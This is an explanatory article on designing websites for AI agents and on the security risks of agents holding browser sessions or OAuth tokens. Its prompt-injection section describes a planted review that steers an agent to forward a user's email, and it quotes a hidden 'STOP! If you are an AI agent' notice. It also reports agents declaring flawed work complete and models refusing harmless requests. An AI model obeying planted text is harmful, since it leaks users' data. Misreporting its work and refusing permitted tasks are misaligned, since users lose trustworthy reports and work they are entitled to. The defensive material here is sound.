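# Making Websites Usable by AI Agents, and the Security Risks of Giving Agents Access to Tools and Accounts

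## How AI agents read websites and act in accounts

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a user's goal through a series of actions, such as clicking, filling in forms or calling other software. Agents now do research, update business records and draft email, much of it through websites designed for people. Web developers study how to build pages that an agent can read and operate without mistakes. Security researchers study what happens when an agent with access to someone's email, files or work accounts reads text that an attacker wrote. The two fields overlap because making an account easier for an agent to use can also increase what a misled agent can do.

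Agents have become fairly capable. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among the model's uses. Anthropic's product page for its own model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that on OSWorld 2.1, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. The best score the page lists on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, is lower, at 53.9%. Agents can also be slow and expensive. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on an earlier version of OSWorld. In *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, the software vendor Browser Use reports that the older Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the 100 real web tasks in the vendor's own benchmark, at a total cost of about $581.

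### One task through the loop

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a web agent as a loop. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, such as "book a dental check-up next Thursday after three o'clock", along with the current observation of the page and a history of earlier observations and actions, and it picks an action. The browser performs the action, the page changes, and the agent receives a new observation. An observation is a rendering of the page as text or as an image, and it can leave out things that are on the page.

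For the dental appointment, the first observation is the clinic's home page, and the model picks the "Appointments" link. The next observation contains a form with a name field, a list of times and a button. The model enters the name, picks 15:30 and presses the button, receiving a new observation of the page before each action.

The format of an agent's action depends on the set-up. In one example from OpenAI's developers' guide to computer use, a model working from screenshots outputs instructions to left-click at x = 405, y = 157 and then type "penguin". In another, the model receives the page's text and a short list of controls, each with a reference, a role and a label, such as a textbox "Name" and a button "Create badge". It replies with the reference of the control to use. In both cases the model only writes a request, which a separate application can either block or carry out and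 return the result.

The loop ends when the model returns no further action or the loop reaches a limit, which was 15 steps in Enomoto and colleagues' experiments. The model's closing message does not prove that the booking exists. OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome. Its booking demonstration asks the user for approval before submitting, then checks the saved fields.

### What the agent receives

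Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, separates what an interface "paints" (colour, shape, spacing and motion) from what it "declares" (the controls, names, states and choices that a program can recover from the page). People rely mostly on what is painted. An agent may get either or both, depending on how its builder feeds it the page.

The DOM, the browser's internal tree of a page's elements, gives an agent the most complete text version of the page, usually as HTML. The agent can infer from the nesting which elements belong together. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide by Kulikowski and More on Google's site for web developers, gives the example of a Buy Now button inside a product's container: the agent assumes that the button belongs to that product. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that the text may also include elements below the visible part of the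 page, which an agent working from screenshots has to scroll to find.

An agent that reads the DOM can miss an element's function when it is visible on screen but not marked in the code. For example, a developer can make a `<div>`, a generic container, look and behave like a button, and the agent may not recognise it as one. Semantic HTML, which uses the standard element for each purpose, avoids this problem. Weaker models also start to name elements that do not exist when they read very long pages.

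Browsers also derive a much shorter accessibility tree from the DOM for screen readers and similar aids. It lists each control's role, name and state. The clinic's form might shrink to three lines: a text box named "Full name", a list named "Time" with the value 15:30, and a button named "Book". On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks such as ordering items and filling in forms, Enomoto and colleagues found that the tree took about 6,700 text tokens per step and the HTML about 56,700. Text tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes text, and developers pay by the token. At $8 per million input text tokens, Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.2, the tree costs roughly 5 cents a step and the HTML 45 cents, before any discount for repeated text.

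Agents sometimes do better with HTML than with the shorter tree. Switching from the tree to HTML raised the share of tasks completed by GPT-5.1 at its higher reasoning setting from 55.8% to 73.3%, and by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 52.4% to 67.0%. The small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. Enomoto and colleagues attribute the gains to layout information that was in the HTML they tested but not in the tree. Current models are more capable than the strong models in that experiment, so the case for HTML is probably stronger now, but it depends on the task. The gains came mainly from filtering and sorting lists and from reading charts. On forms for creating records, the benchmark's closest equivalent to a booking, thirteen of the fifteen model configurations did worse with HTML.

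The accessibility tree also lacks any information that is missing from the markup. *Region4Web* (2026), which describes a method for grouping the tree's contents into regions, identifies problems with non-semantic code and with pages that render through a canvas, an element on which a script draws pixels directly. If the clinic draws its calendar on a canvas, the tree may contain no dates.

A screenshot shows the model how the page looks, including the size, colour and position of its controls. These cues are useful, and Kulikowski and More expect an agent to treat a big Delete button with more caution than a small Help link. To act, the model must supply screen coordinates or, if the software has drawn numbered marks over the controls, the number of a mark. Coordinates add a chance of error because a model that has found the right button can still miss it. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark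 built around individual page components, compares these methods on the same tasks.

Screenshots are unreliable when the layout keeps shifting, or when a transparent layer covers the form and the visual analysis discards whatever is underneath. The analysis may also miss very small controls, so Kulikowski and More advise making them larger than 8 square pixels. A screenshot doesn't show what a button does. Their guide says screenshots are slow and use many text tokens, so they are better as a backup. Enomoto and colleagues, however, found that screenshots added little input at their settings. Adding one to the accessibility tree raised the average input only from 6,720 to 7,446 tokens, and GPT-5.1 gained 3.9 points at its higher reasoning setting.

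Some pages also carry structured data, which are facts in a fixed machine-readable format such as JSON-LD (JavaScript Object Notation for Linked Data). The clinic might list its address, opening hours and prices there, and an agent can copy them without interpreting the layout. But if the clinic corrects its Thursday hours on the visible page and forgets to update the JSON-LD, the agent may plan around the old hours. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) recommends timestamps on changeable information for this reason.

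Ordinary text can lose its context in a similar way. In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, an article on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, Jesus and Morrison describe the company's old manuals. A person who opens one sees a large banner marking the product as deprecated. A program collecting text for a language model may take in the instructions without the banner, and an agent may then recommend the outdated product.

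The DOM, the accessibility tree and the rendered image each omit some information about a page, so many agents combine them. They take the list of controls from the DOM and the accessibility tree, then check it against the image.

### How a booking goes wrong

Elnaffar and Rashidi's review of earlier studies sorts web agents' failures into four types, including observation and grounding failures. In an observation failure, the agent receives an incomplete or inconsistent version of the page. For example, if a clinic's calendar is missing from the accessibility tree, the agent may report that no appointments are free. In a grounding failure, the model chooses the right action but applies it to the wrong element, such as an identical booking button under another dentist's name.

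An execution failure occurs when the agent tries to act but something blocks it, such as a cookie notice that covers the button and intercepts the click, or a site that requires a new login halfway through the form. A decision failure is a wrong choice despite sufficient information. The agent might book a 14:30 appointment because it was first in the list, although the user asked for a time after 15:00. One failure often leads to another. For example, an agent that misread the calendar may then choose logically among the wrong dates.

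Researchers classify these errors differently, which makes error counts hard to compare across papers. Enomoto and colleagues count any action that the browser cannot perform as a grounding error, including a click that an overlapping element intercepts. Elnaffar and Rashidi classify missed clicks as execution errors. Counts can still be compared within one experiment. GPT-5.1 made fewer errors, especially intercepted clicks, when it was given HTML instead of the tree. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that the model used the layout code to work out which element was on top. The same change led gpt-oss-20b to name many more non-existent elements.

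Better markup can prevent many of the problems with observation, grounding and execution. Decisions depend more on the model, although a stale price or a missing condition can also lead to bad decisions.

### Three levels of access

If an agent botches a booking, the user loses some time and may have to pay a cancellation fee. How much more harm an agent can do depends on what it can access.

In the most limited arrangement, an agent only reads public pages. It can look up the clinic's hours, prices and reviews. It has no login, so it cannot see or change anything in the user's accounts.

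The agent may need access to the user's clinic account to book in their name. The quick solution is to let it work in a browser where the user is already logged in. The clinic's site then generally treats the agent's clicks as the user's own, as does every other site where that browser is logged in, including webmail and the bank. The login sets no separate limits for the agent. Jesus and Morrison call this workaround "arguably unsafe" and prefer OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act in their account on another without sharing a password.

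OAuth makes possible a third arrangement, in which the agent holds a credential of its own and works while the user is away. Suppose the user wants the assistant to watch Gmail for the clinic's confirmation. Google's *Implement server-side authorization* sets out the steps:

1. The user sees a dialog that names the permissions the assistant wants, and agrees.
2. The assistant's server receives a one-time code and exchanges it for an access token, a credential that it attaches to each request to Gmail. The token works for a limited time.
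3. If the assistant asked for offline access, it also receives a refresh token, which it stores, generally in a database, and uses to obtain a new access token whenever the old one expires.

After that, the user does not see the dialog again unless the assistant asks for different permissions or changes its registered identity. An access token usually works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who copies the token gets the same access.

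Each permission an access token grants is called a scope. With `gmail.readonly` the assistant can view messages and settings, which is all it needs to find the clinic's confirmation. With `gmail.send` it can send mail on the user's behalf. A much wider scope lets it read, compose, send and permanently delete everything in the mailbox. Google's documentation advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will do, and it puts reading the mailbox in a stricter class than sending from it. An access token can therefore permit much less than a logged-in browser does, but it is the more serious grant because it lasts longer and the agent can use it when nobody is watching.

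An agent with a token can call tools instead of clicking through pages. A tool is a named function with a description and defined inputs, such as `book_appointment`, which takes a name, a date and a time. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets servers offer tools and data to agents. The agent requests the server's list of tools, the model picks one, and the agent sends back the tool's name and inputs. Jesus and Morrison reproduce the public description of a server with one tool, `search`, which searches documentation and takes only a query as input.

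The Model Context Protocol specification lets the model choose when to call a tool, and a server may show only the tools that the user's granted scopes permit. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the design of that check to the application's developer. WebMCP, a draft browser interface, lets web pages open in the browser provide tools too.

### Prompt injection

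Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents together at each step. Google's guidance for people who build browser agents (Chrome for Developers, 2026) explains that a language model treats all of this as a single sequence of text tokens. A user's request to book a check-up and a sentence in a patient's review of the clinic therefore reach the model in the same form. Labeling the review as untrusted helps, but the label is also text in that sequence.

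Cloudflare's documentation contains a harmless version of the technique. Jesus and Morrison report that every HTML page there includes a hidden notice that begins "STOP! If you are an AI agent or LLM, read this before continuing" and then tells the agent to fetch a shorter version of the page. The user never asked for this and never sees the notice, but an agent that obeys it saves some money. An attacker can use the same mechanism to give an agent harmful instructions, and can do so without owning the site by posting a comment on an otherwise trustworthy page.

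One of the clinic's reviews could contain an instruction for booking assistants to send the patient's latest emails to a certain address before continuing. An agent that only reads public pages can't access those emails. If it tries to obey, it may abandon the task or repeat something false, and at worst it passes on what the user typed into the request.

In a logged-in browser, the same review can lead the agent to the user's mail. Browsers separate sites by origin (the scheme, host and port in a web address), so code on the clinic's page ordinarily cannot read a webmail page in the next tab. The agent can cross that boundary because it can read and type into both pages. It can open the webmail, copy the messages and send them, and the mail provider sees what looks like the user's own activity. Chrome for Developers therefore advises builders to restrict an agent to the origins its task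 requires. A user who is watching may also notice the wrong tab opening and stop the run.

An assistant with an access token for both reading and sending email does not need to open a browser tab. It can read the review and forward the messages in the middle of the night, and it can do this repeatedly for as long as the refresh token remains valid. The attacker may not need the clinic's page either, because an assistant that monitors an inbox reads whatever strangers send to it. Researchers have extracted data from connected email accounts this way.

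This attack does not work every time. The model may well ignore the review, and some models include safety layers meant to make it do so. But a language model's output is probabilistic, and Chrome for Developers says that safety inside the model cannot be guaranteed. The token's scopes stay the same however the model responds to the review. If the user granted only `gmail.readonly`, the agent cannot send the messages through Gmail even if the review has misled it, and the attacker has to find another tool that can send them.

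## Two experiments on what makes a website easier for agents

Poor markup causes many of an agent's mistakes, so a site's owner can prevent some of them by fixing the markup, without waiting for a better model. Two projects from 2026 measured how much such fixes help. Elnaffar and Rashidi built two versions of one online shop and tested the same agents on both. Gao tested single components, such as menus and date pickers, and turned the results into a set of design rules called Affora. Gao then applied the rules to other people's software.

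### One shop in two versions

Both shops had the same products, prices, stock, ratings and checkout. The baseline shop was an ordinary site for people. It kept its product data inside JavaScript, the code that runs in the browser, and labelled only some of its controls in the markup. The agent-ready shop also published the product data as separate JSON files and as JSON-LD. It labelled more of its elements and included the product's ID, name and stock level in the code for its cart buttons. It also had extra pages of evidence, dates on information that could change, and clearer descriptions of what each product was for.

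Elnaffar and Rashidi gave five tasks to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, using browser-use, an open-source program that connects a language model to a browser. Each model attempted each task ten times in each shop, for a total of 300 runs. An agent could take at most 30 steps per run. The researchers restarted the server and created a new browser profile before every run, so nothing carried over between runs.

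Two annotators then marked the runs as passes if they met all the main requirements of the task, partial if they reached the main goal but left a smaller problem, and failures if they missed the goal or broke an important instruction. Agents passed 134 of 150 runs (89.3%) in the agent-ready shop and 74 of 150 (49.3%) in the baseline shop. They also took fewer steps in the agent-ready shop, averaging 6.49 instead of 9.31.

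| Task | Passes, baseline shop | Passes, agent-ready shop | Gain in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a product and using the cart | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 29 of 30 (96.7%) | 23.4 | 0.026 |
| 2. Extracting product details | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 76.7 | below 0.001 |
| 3. Comparing products | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 76.6 | below 0.001 |
| 4. Choosing under several constraints | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) | 16.7 | 0.267 |
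| 5. Finding a store policy | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 6.7 | 0.761 |

The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two shops were equally easy. By the usual threshold of 0.05, Tasks 4 and 5 show no significant gain. Elnaffar and Rashidi intended Task 5, the policy task, to be easy, and agents already did fairly well on it in the baseline shop. Task 4, which has several constraints, was difficult in both shops. The paper's abstract lists multi-constraint selection among the largest gains, but the result for Task 4 gives little support for that. Redesign may still help on Task 4, though, because thirty runs per shop can easily miss a real gain of 17 points.

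Extraction and comparison account for 46 of the 60 additional passes. Agents in the baseline shop often found the right product page but left out part of what the user had asked for. The annotators marked 43 baseline runs as partial, compared with 3 in the agent-ready shop.

If partial results count as successes, the agent-ready shop has 137 successes (91.3%) and the baseline shop has 117 (78.0%), so the gain shrinks from 40 points to about 13. Failures fell by 20 and partial results by 40, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from completing answers that were already partly right. That is still useful, since a shopper can buy the wrong product because of an incomplete comparison. But an owner who wants to help agents that currently fail should expect a gain closer to 13 points.

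### Better structure or more information

Elnaffar and Rashidi altered the shop's structure and added to its contents without testing the changes separately, so the gain can only be attributed to all the changes together. An agent that can fetch a file with every product's specifications hardly needs to understand the page, so the button labels may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. The file may explain much of the improvement, since the two tasks with by far the biggest gains, extraction and comparison, are the ones where a complete data file would help most. Elnaffar and Rashidi call for ablation studies, which remove one feature at a time to measure what each contributes.

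The marking is another weak point. Much of the gain depends on whether the annotators marked answers as complete or only mostly complete, which is partly a matter of judgement. They worked from the agents' logs and output, and Elnaffar and Rashidi do not report hiding from them which shop a run came from.

The 300 runs also provide less evidence than 300 independent runs would. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so ten attempts by one model at one task tend to resemble each other. The significance tests still treat them as separate observations, although each shop has only 15 distinct combinations of task and model. All three models improved, which is some reassurance, but the p-values are probably too small.

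All three models date from 2025 and were already old when the paper appeared in July 2026. Even among them, the model that did best on the baseline shop gained the least from the agent-ready version when partial results are counted. Grok 4 Fast reached the main goal in 46 of 50 baseline runs and 48 of 50 agent-ready runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained 18 points on that measure.

### Sixty components and two repairs

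Gao's component study comes closer to isolating the effect of structure, because it kept the content of each task the same and changed only how the control was implemented. Developers usually take menus, date pickers and other controls ready-made from a component library. Gao compared sixty interactive components in plain semantic HTML with their equivalents from eight common libraries.

A mid-tier model completed 91% of the tasks with plain HTML. With the libraries, its completion rate ranged from 86.7% for Tailwind to 68.3% for Material UI. It completed 76% with React Aria, which Adobe designed around accessibility.

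A person would have found the tasks much the same in every version, but the page's code differed after the browser had rendered it. Some menus add their options to the page only when someone opens them. Some controls have a role or current state that is hard to determine from the code. Many sites also report success with a toast, a small message that disappears after a few seconds. An agent that next observes the page after the toast has gone has no sign that its action worked. The agent failed all three attempts with the toasts from Bootstrap, Mantine and shadcn/ui. It managed a slider in at most one of three attempts in every version, including plain HTML.

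Gao also repaired components in two steps, starting with ones on which agents succeeded 43% of the time. Correcting the semantics raised this to 67%. On the clinic's booking form, that would mean replacing a `<div>` that only looks like a button with a real button. Gao then put the available choices and the current state into the page's code, and success rose to 90%. On the clinic's form, the appointment times would be in the code before anyone opened the list, and the confirmation would stay on the page as text.

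Almost half of the improvement came from this last repair, which an ordinary accessibility reviewer might not request. Accessibility standards allow a menu to keep its options out of the page until the user opens it, and they allow a brief message if a screen reader can announce it. Both can work for a blind person who is listening continuously. But an agent sees the page only at intervals, so it may miss the message, and it may not guess that the option it needs is inside a closed menu.

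### How much appearance matters

In another study, Gao kept the code the same and changed the styling of five components, using sixteen visual themes and six kinds of layout. Agents reading the DOM completed 99.5% of the tasks both across the themes and with the browser's native controls. Agents working from images completed 92% across the themes and 94% with native controls. Gao also varied individual visual cues, from styling that contradicts familiar conventions to styling that reinforces them. Completion stayed between 98.7% and 99.8%, with no steady trend.

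This is good news for designers, but the tasks were easy. Nearly every attempt succeeded, so the results show little about which styles are better. In the test of visual cues, the agents also received images with marks on the controls, so they did not have to find a button by sight.

*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with agents that had to interpret screenshots. The researchers built variants of a simplified word processor with controls and states that were easier to see, in one example just by enlarging the buttons. The success rate rose from 13% to 31% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and from 26% to 49% for Agent-S3, which combines GPT-5.4 Mini with a separate model for locating controls. Appearance probably has little effect on an agent that already has a list of the controls, but a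 considerable effect on a weak model that must find them in the image.

### Design advice that does not carry over to agents

Much standard advice on interface design is based on the limits of human attention and memory. Gao tested seven established principles in controlled comparisons, measuring whether agents completed more tasks or needed less interaction.

Designers often split a long form into short steps so people don't feel overwhelmed. Splitting the form gave agents more work and was not shown to improve completion. A model can read the long form in one observation, while each extra screen requires another observation and another decision. Explaining why a control is disabled did not consistently help agents either.

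Other advice held only under certain conditions. Consistency between pages matters when an agent has to reuse something it learned earlier, but matters less when it interprets each screen separately. Keeping options visible helps people because they recognise an option more easily than they recall it. It helps an agent only if the option is in its current observation, because a menu the agent saw four pages ago may no longer be in the history it receives.

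Error messages with instructions for fixing the problem did help agents recover. If the clinic's form displays "Choose a time after 15:00" instead of "Invalid selection", the agent can correct its choice without trial and error.

Confirmation dialogs are harder to judge. Affora's rules favour letting users reverse an action instead, and Gao found that the dialogs made tasks longer for agents but did not measure the harm they prevent. An agent might order the wrong item or follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a review. Giving a person the chance to refuse is then worth a few seconds, especially before actions that may be irreversible, such as sending an email.

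Liu and colleagues studied the same question using Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, a checklist designers have used since the 1990s. They judged that five apply directly to agents, including consistency, error prevention and help with recovering from errors, and that the other five need additions. For example, minimalist design encourages icons without text, which an agent may confuse. In a reading program that imitates a paper book, the user may have to swipe to turn the page, which an agent may never try.

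Liu and colleagues' word processor already followed Nielsen's heuristics. When they added all their own recommendations, including stable layouts, explicit controls and instructions written for agents, the success rate rose from 13% to 59% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 21% to 61% for Agent-S3. These gains are large partly because the researchers designed the tasks around the parts of the interface they had changed, so ordinary tasks would probably benefit less.

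There is little evidence about human users, and Gao did not test any. Liu and colleagues showed people six screenshots of each version of a task and asked them to compare the two for appearance, fluency, layout and overall usability. Most answers were ties, so an obvious loss of usability is unlikely, but people notice different things when they use software for an afternoon than when they look at screenshots.

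### Testing the rules on other people's software

A researcher who writes both the rules and the test pages can easily end up choosing problems that the rules solve. Gao therefore applied Affora to a demonstration shop running on the e-commerce software Magento, four business applications, and WebShop, a simulated shop for testing agents.

The rules helped when an interface had the fault they address, but made little difference otherwise. In shadcn-admin, an administration template, agents had trouble finding items behind labels that did not describe them. After the redesign, success on these tasks rose from 16 of 71 attempts (23%) to 46 of 72 (64%). When labels did describe the items behind them, success went from 79% to 74%, and for items already in view it went from 93% to 90%. Success rates barely changed for a dashboard template and for Atomic CRM, a program for managing customer records.

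In the Magento shop, Gao deliberately introduced a fault into working components and then applied the matching rule. The fault reduced successful attempts from 33 of 216 to 16, and the rule brought them back up to 34. Agents still failed about 84% of the time after the repair, for reasons the rule did not address.

WebShop's product options use radio buttons that the page hides from view. Affora's published rules did not cover this pattern, and success stayed at 9 of 117 attempts after Gao applied them. Gao then added a rule for hidden radio buttons, and success rose to 80 of 117 (68%), so this one small fault had been blocking most of the attempts. Because Gao wrote the new rule after seeing the failure, the increase is not evidence that the original rules generalise.

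Affora includes automatic checks for some of its rules. Gao treats passing them as a minimum, since a page may have a fault that the checks don't cover. The same caution applies to any agent readiness score based on a page's features without having an agent attempt a task.

### Accessibility markup, instruction files and tools

An owner can also leave the visible interface unchanged and give agents something extra. Gao tested several ways of doing this against a full Affora redesign, using sites built for the experiment.

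| Version of the site | Main tasks completed | Harder tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 46 of 60 (77%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| ARIA and structured data added | 45 of 60 (75%) | 29 of 33 (88%) |
| Instruction file added | 60 of 60 (100%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| Affora redesign | 60 of 60 (100%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |

ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications) is a standard set of attributes that describe a control's role, name and state to assistive software. Adding ARIA and structured data together made no consistent difference. Agents given an instruction file, a text file named agent.md with guidance about the site, did as well on the main tasks as agents using the redesign, but failed one of the harder tasks. The tasks labelled harder were no harder than the main ones for agents using the original interface, so they are of little use for comparing the methods.

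Gao also gave agents WebMCP-style tools to call, and the agents completed all 55 attempts. But the tools covered a different set of tasks, so this result can't be compared directly with the others.

An instruction file is far cheaper than a redesign, and these results make it the obvious thing to try first. Someone has to update it when the site changes, just as the clinic has to keep its structured data up to date. It also works only if agents act on guidance from the websites they visit. Developers who train agents to be wary of such text, to protect against prompt injection, may make instruction files less effective.

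ARIA and structured data did poorly in Gao's comparison, although both were part of the successful package in the shop experiment. This is probably because the agents faced different problems. Structured data helps an agent that is missing a fact, such as a product's weight. Gao's comparison focused on faults in the interface, and an attribute that describes a control does not make it work or supply its missing options.

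Accessibility and agent usability therefore overlap only partly. Semantic HTML helps both screen readers and agents, and it did better than all eight component libraries. Adding attributes to a poorly built control may help an agent much less. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, argues that accessible sites help agents but calls this a side effect. He thinks owners should make their sites accessible because people with a wide range of abilities need to use the web.

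Zecchini, who works at the web consultancy Merj, began testing agents in November 2025. He warns that a scenario that failed in December may pass today, and that a new model may fail in a different way. An owner who tunes a site to one model's weaknesses may therefore have to do it again within months. Accessibility is a more lasting reason to improve a site, because a properly labelled button will remain useful to people with screen readers.

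### Whether stronger models make redesign unnecessary

Most of the evidence for redesign comes from small, cheap or old models. The best current agents do very well on interfaces that nobody adapted for them. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which draw much of their interface on a canvas. The agents worked only from screenshots, with no accessibility tree and no text extracted from the documents. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Five models, including the fairly small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points through errors in clicking, typing or saving.

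Scores on other tests have also risen quickly. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a control in a screenshot, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of difficult browser tasks from the company Browserbase, Claude Fable 5 completed 57% and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 82%, according to Tabbit (2026). Browser Use finds that stronger models make fewer small mistakes, such as missing one condition or answering before they have enough evidence. Such mistakes probably caused many of the partial results in the baseline shop.

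Live websites are harder for agents to use than office programs, which are familiar and stable and let a logged-in user work undisturbed. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 real sites, such as making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The test software intercepted the final request, so that no order or application went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 had scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, another test on live sites. Part of the gap is because the Online-Mind2Web tasks are read-only, by Zhang and colleagues' classification. The two tests also used different software to connect the model to the browser.

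The failures in ClawBench show the limits of redesigning websites. Bot-detection systems often blocked the agents, some models refused harmless requests that had real consequences, and others stopped before the last step. Clearer markup would not have fixed any of these problems. The models dated from the spring of 2026, but the 33.3% was still the highest ClawBench score on Steel.dev's leaderboard in July, when the best score on Online-Mind2Web was 97.0%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and would very likely do better, but bot detection may block even a model that reads pages perfectly.

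The case for redesign is stronger on cost. When Artificial Analysis repeated the office tasks with tools that let the models work on the files through code instead of the browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost about $0.09 instead of $0.17, and one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. In the shop experiment, the agent-ready version reduced the text tokens that the models read by 19% to 40%. Gao found that total tokens fell by 24% to 41% in a longer workflow, but had only one or two successful pairs of runs per condition. Whoever runs the agent keeps most of these savings, while the shop's owner pays for the redesign and profits only if it leads to more completed purchases.

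For the best models, then, redesigning a website is becoming more a way to save money than a requirement for completing tasks. Neither Elnaffar and Rashidi nor Gao tested a frontier model, so how much redesign would still raise completion rates is unknown, but the gain is probably small on ordinary pages. The argument that cheaper models still need help is also weakening. Gao's models included GPT-5.6 Terra at a low reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, at its highest setting, is among the models that scored 98% on the office tasks, and it cost 17 cents an attempt.

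Agents are still bad at noticing their own mistakes. They lost most of their points on the office tasks by misreading the screen. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation, according to Artificial Analysis. Running the task again often doesn't help, because a model tends to get the same items wrong each time. If a confirmation stays on the page as text and lists the date, time and price, the user can at least check the agent's report against it.

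## Cloudflare's agent readiness score and what it measures

On 17 April 2026, Cloudflare launched a free scanner that tests how ready a site is for agents, much more quickly than running 300 trials would. It takes the site's address and returns a score out of 100, a level from 0 to 5 and the result of each check. For each failed check, it supplies a prompt that the owner can paste into a coding agent. The scanner also has an MCP server, so agents can run scans themselves.

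Cloudflare's agent readiness score measures a website's support for a list of technical standards. The scanner requests the homepage and a few files at fixed addresses, then examines the responses, without having an agent attempt a task.

### What the scanner checks

The table is based on Jesus and Morrison's launch article and the scanner's documentation, Cloudflare's *Is Your Site Agent-Ready?*, which gives the passing criteria. An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or actions from another.

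| Check | What a site needs to pass | Counts by default |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A plain-text file with at least one entry for crawlers | Yes |
| Sitemap | A valid list of the site's pages | Yes |
| Link headers | Pointers to useful resources, sent with the homepage | Yes |
| Markdown on request | A Markdown homepage for programs that ask for it | Yes |
| llms.txt | A text file that introduces the site to language models | No |
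| AI bot rules | Entries in robots.txt that apply to AI crawlers | Yes |
| Content Signals | Preferences about AI use, stated in robots.txt | Yes |
| Web Bot Auth | Public keys that identify the site's own bots | No |
| API catalog | A list of the site's APIs | Yes |
| MCP server card | A description of the site's MCP server | Yes |
| Agent skills index | A list of instructions for particular tasks | Yes |
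| OAuth discovery (two checks) | Files that show where to request access | Yes |
| WebMCP | Tools that the page itself offers to agents | Yes |
| Payment protocols | Support for x402 and similar standards | No |

Robots.txt, a convention from 1994, lists the parts of a site that crawlers may visit, and well-behaved crawlers read it first. A sitemap lets an agent find a clinic's price list without following every link. Link headers arrive with the server's response, so a program can locate the API catalog before it reads any HTML.

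The check for AI bot rules is easy to pass because it tests only whether a rule exists. A general rule for all crawlers is enough, and under the published criteria, a site that bans every AI crawler also passes. Content Signals are more specific. They state separately whether developers may train AI on the content, whether search results may include it, and whether an AI system may use it as input for an answer. The clinic could write `ai-train=no, search=yes, ai-input=yes`. Crawlers can ignore these signals, as they can ignore robots.txt.

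The API catalog, the MCP server card and the OAuth files matter to agents that do more than read. The card describes a server's tools and login requirements before an agent connects, although a valid card can pass the check with little more than the server's name. The OAuth files show an agent where to send its user to approve access.

Among the payment standards, x402 lets a server answer a request with a price, which the agent pays before repeating the request. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol gives agents a standard description of a shop's services, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol does the same in its own format. Jesus and Morrison say none of these counts towards the score. According to the documentation, they do count towards it for sites that appear to sell things, but no level depends on them.

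The levels are cumulative. Level 1 requires two of the first three checks in the table, Level 2 adds AI bot rules and Content Signals, and Level 3 adds Markdown. Level 4 also requires an API catalog, an MCP server card, a skills index or a card that describes the site's own agent to other agents. Level 5 requires further items, such as the OAuth files. A company with a popular API and an excellent MCP server therefore can't rise above Level 1 until it publishes Content Signals.

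### One page as HTML and as Markdown

Markdown is a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and links with a few symbols. A program asks for it by adding the line `Accept: text/markdown` to its request, and a browser that asks for the same address still gets HTML. A very short clinic page might arrive like this as HTML:

```html
<nav><a href="/">Home</a> <a href="/team">Dentists</a></nav>
<main class="page page-hours">
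  <h1>Opening hours</h1>
  <p class="lead">Thursday: <strong>9:00 to 17:00</strong></p>
</main>
<script src="/menu.js"></script>
```

The Markdown version would contain only this:

```
# Opening hours

Thursday: **9:00 to 17:00**
```

The difference is much larger on a real page. According to Cloudflare's *AI consumability*, a beginner's guide in the company's documentation takes 15,229 text tokens as HTML and 2,110 as Markdown. At $8 per million input text tokens, the HTML version costs roughly 12 cents and the Markdown version roughly 2 cents.

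Cloudflare can convert pages to Markdown for sites on its network. According to its *Markdown for Agents*, Cloudflare fetches the HTML from the site's server, removes menus, scripts and styling, and keeps any JSON-LD at the end. It also includes text hidden behind tabs, which prevents one of the problems Gao found, in which agents overlooked options inside closed menus. But the Markdown is only for reading, so an agent still needs the ordinary page to book an appointment.

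Search Engine Journal reports that John Mueller of Google called serving Markdown to AI bots "a stupid idea" and questioned whether they could parse its links properly. The more practical limit is that many agents never request Markdown. In February 2026, Jesus and Morrison found that only three of seven agents, the programming tools Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor, requested it by default. Cloudflare therefore also publishes each page of its documentation as Markdown at a separate address.

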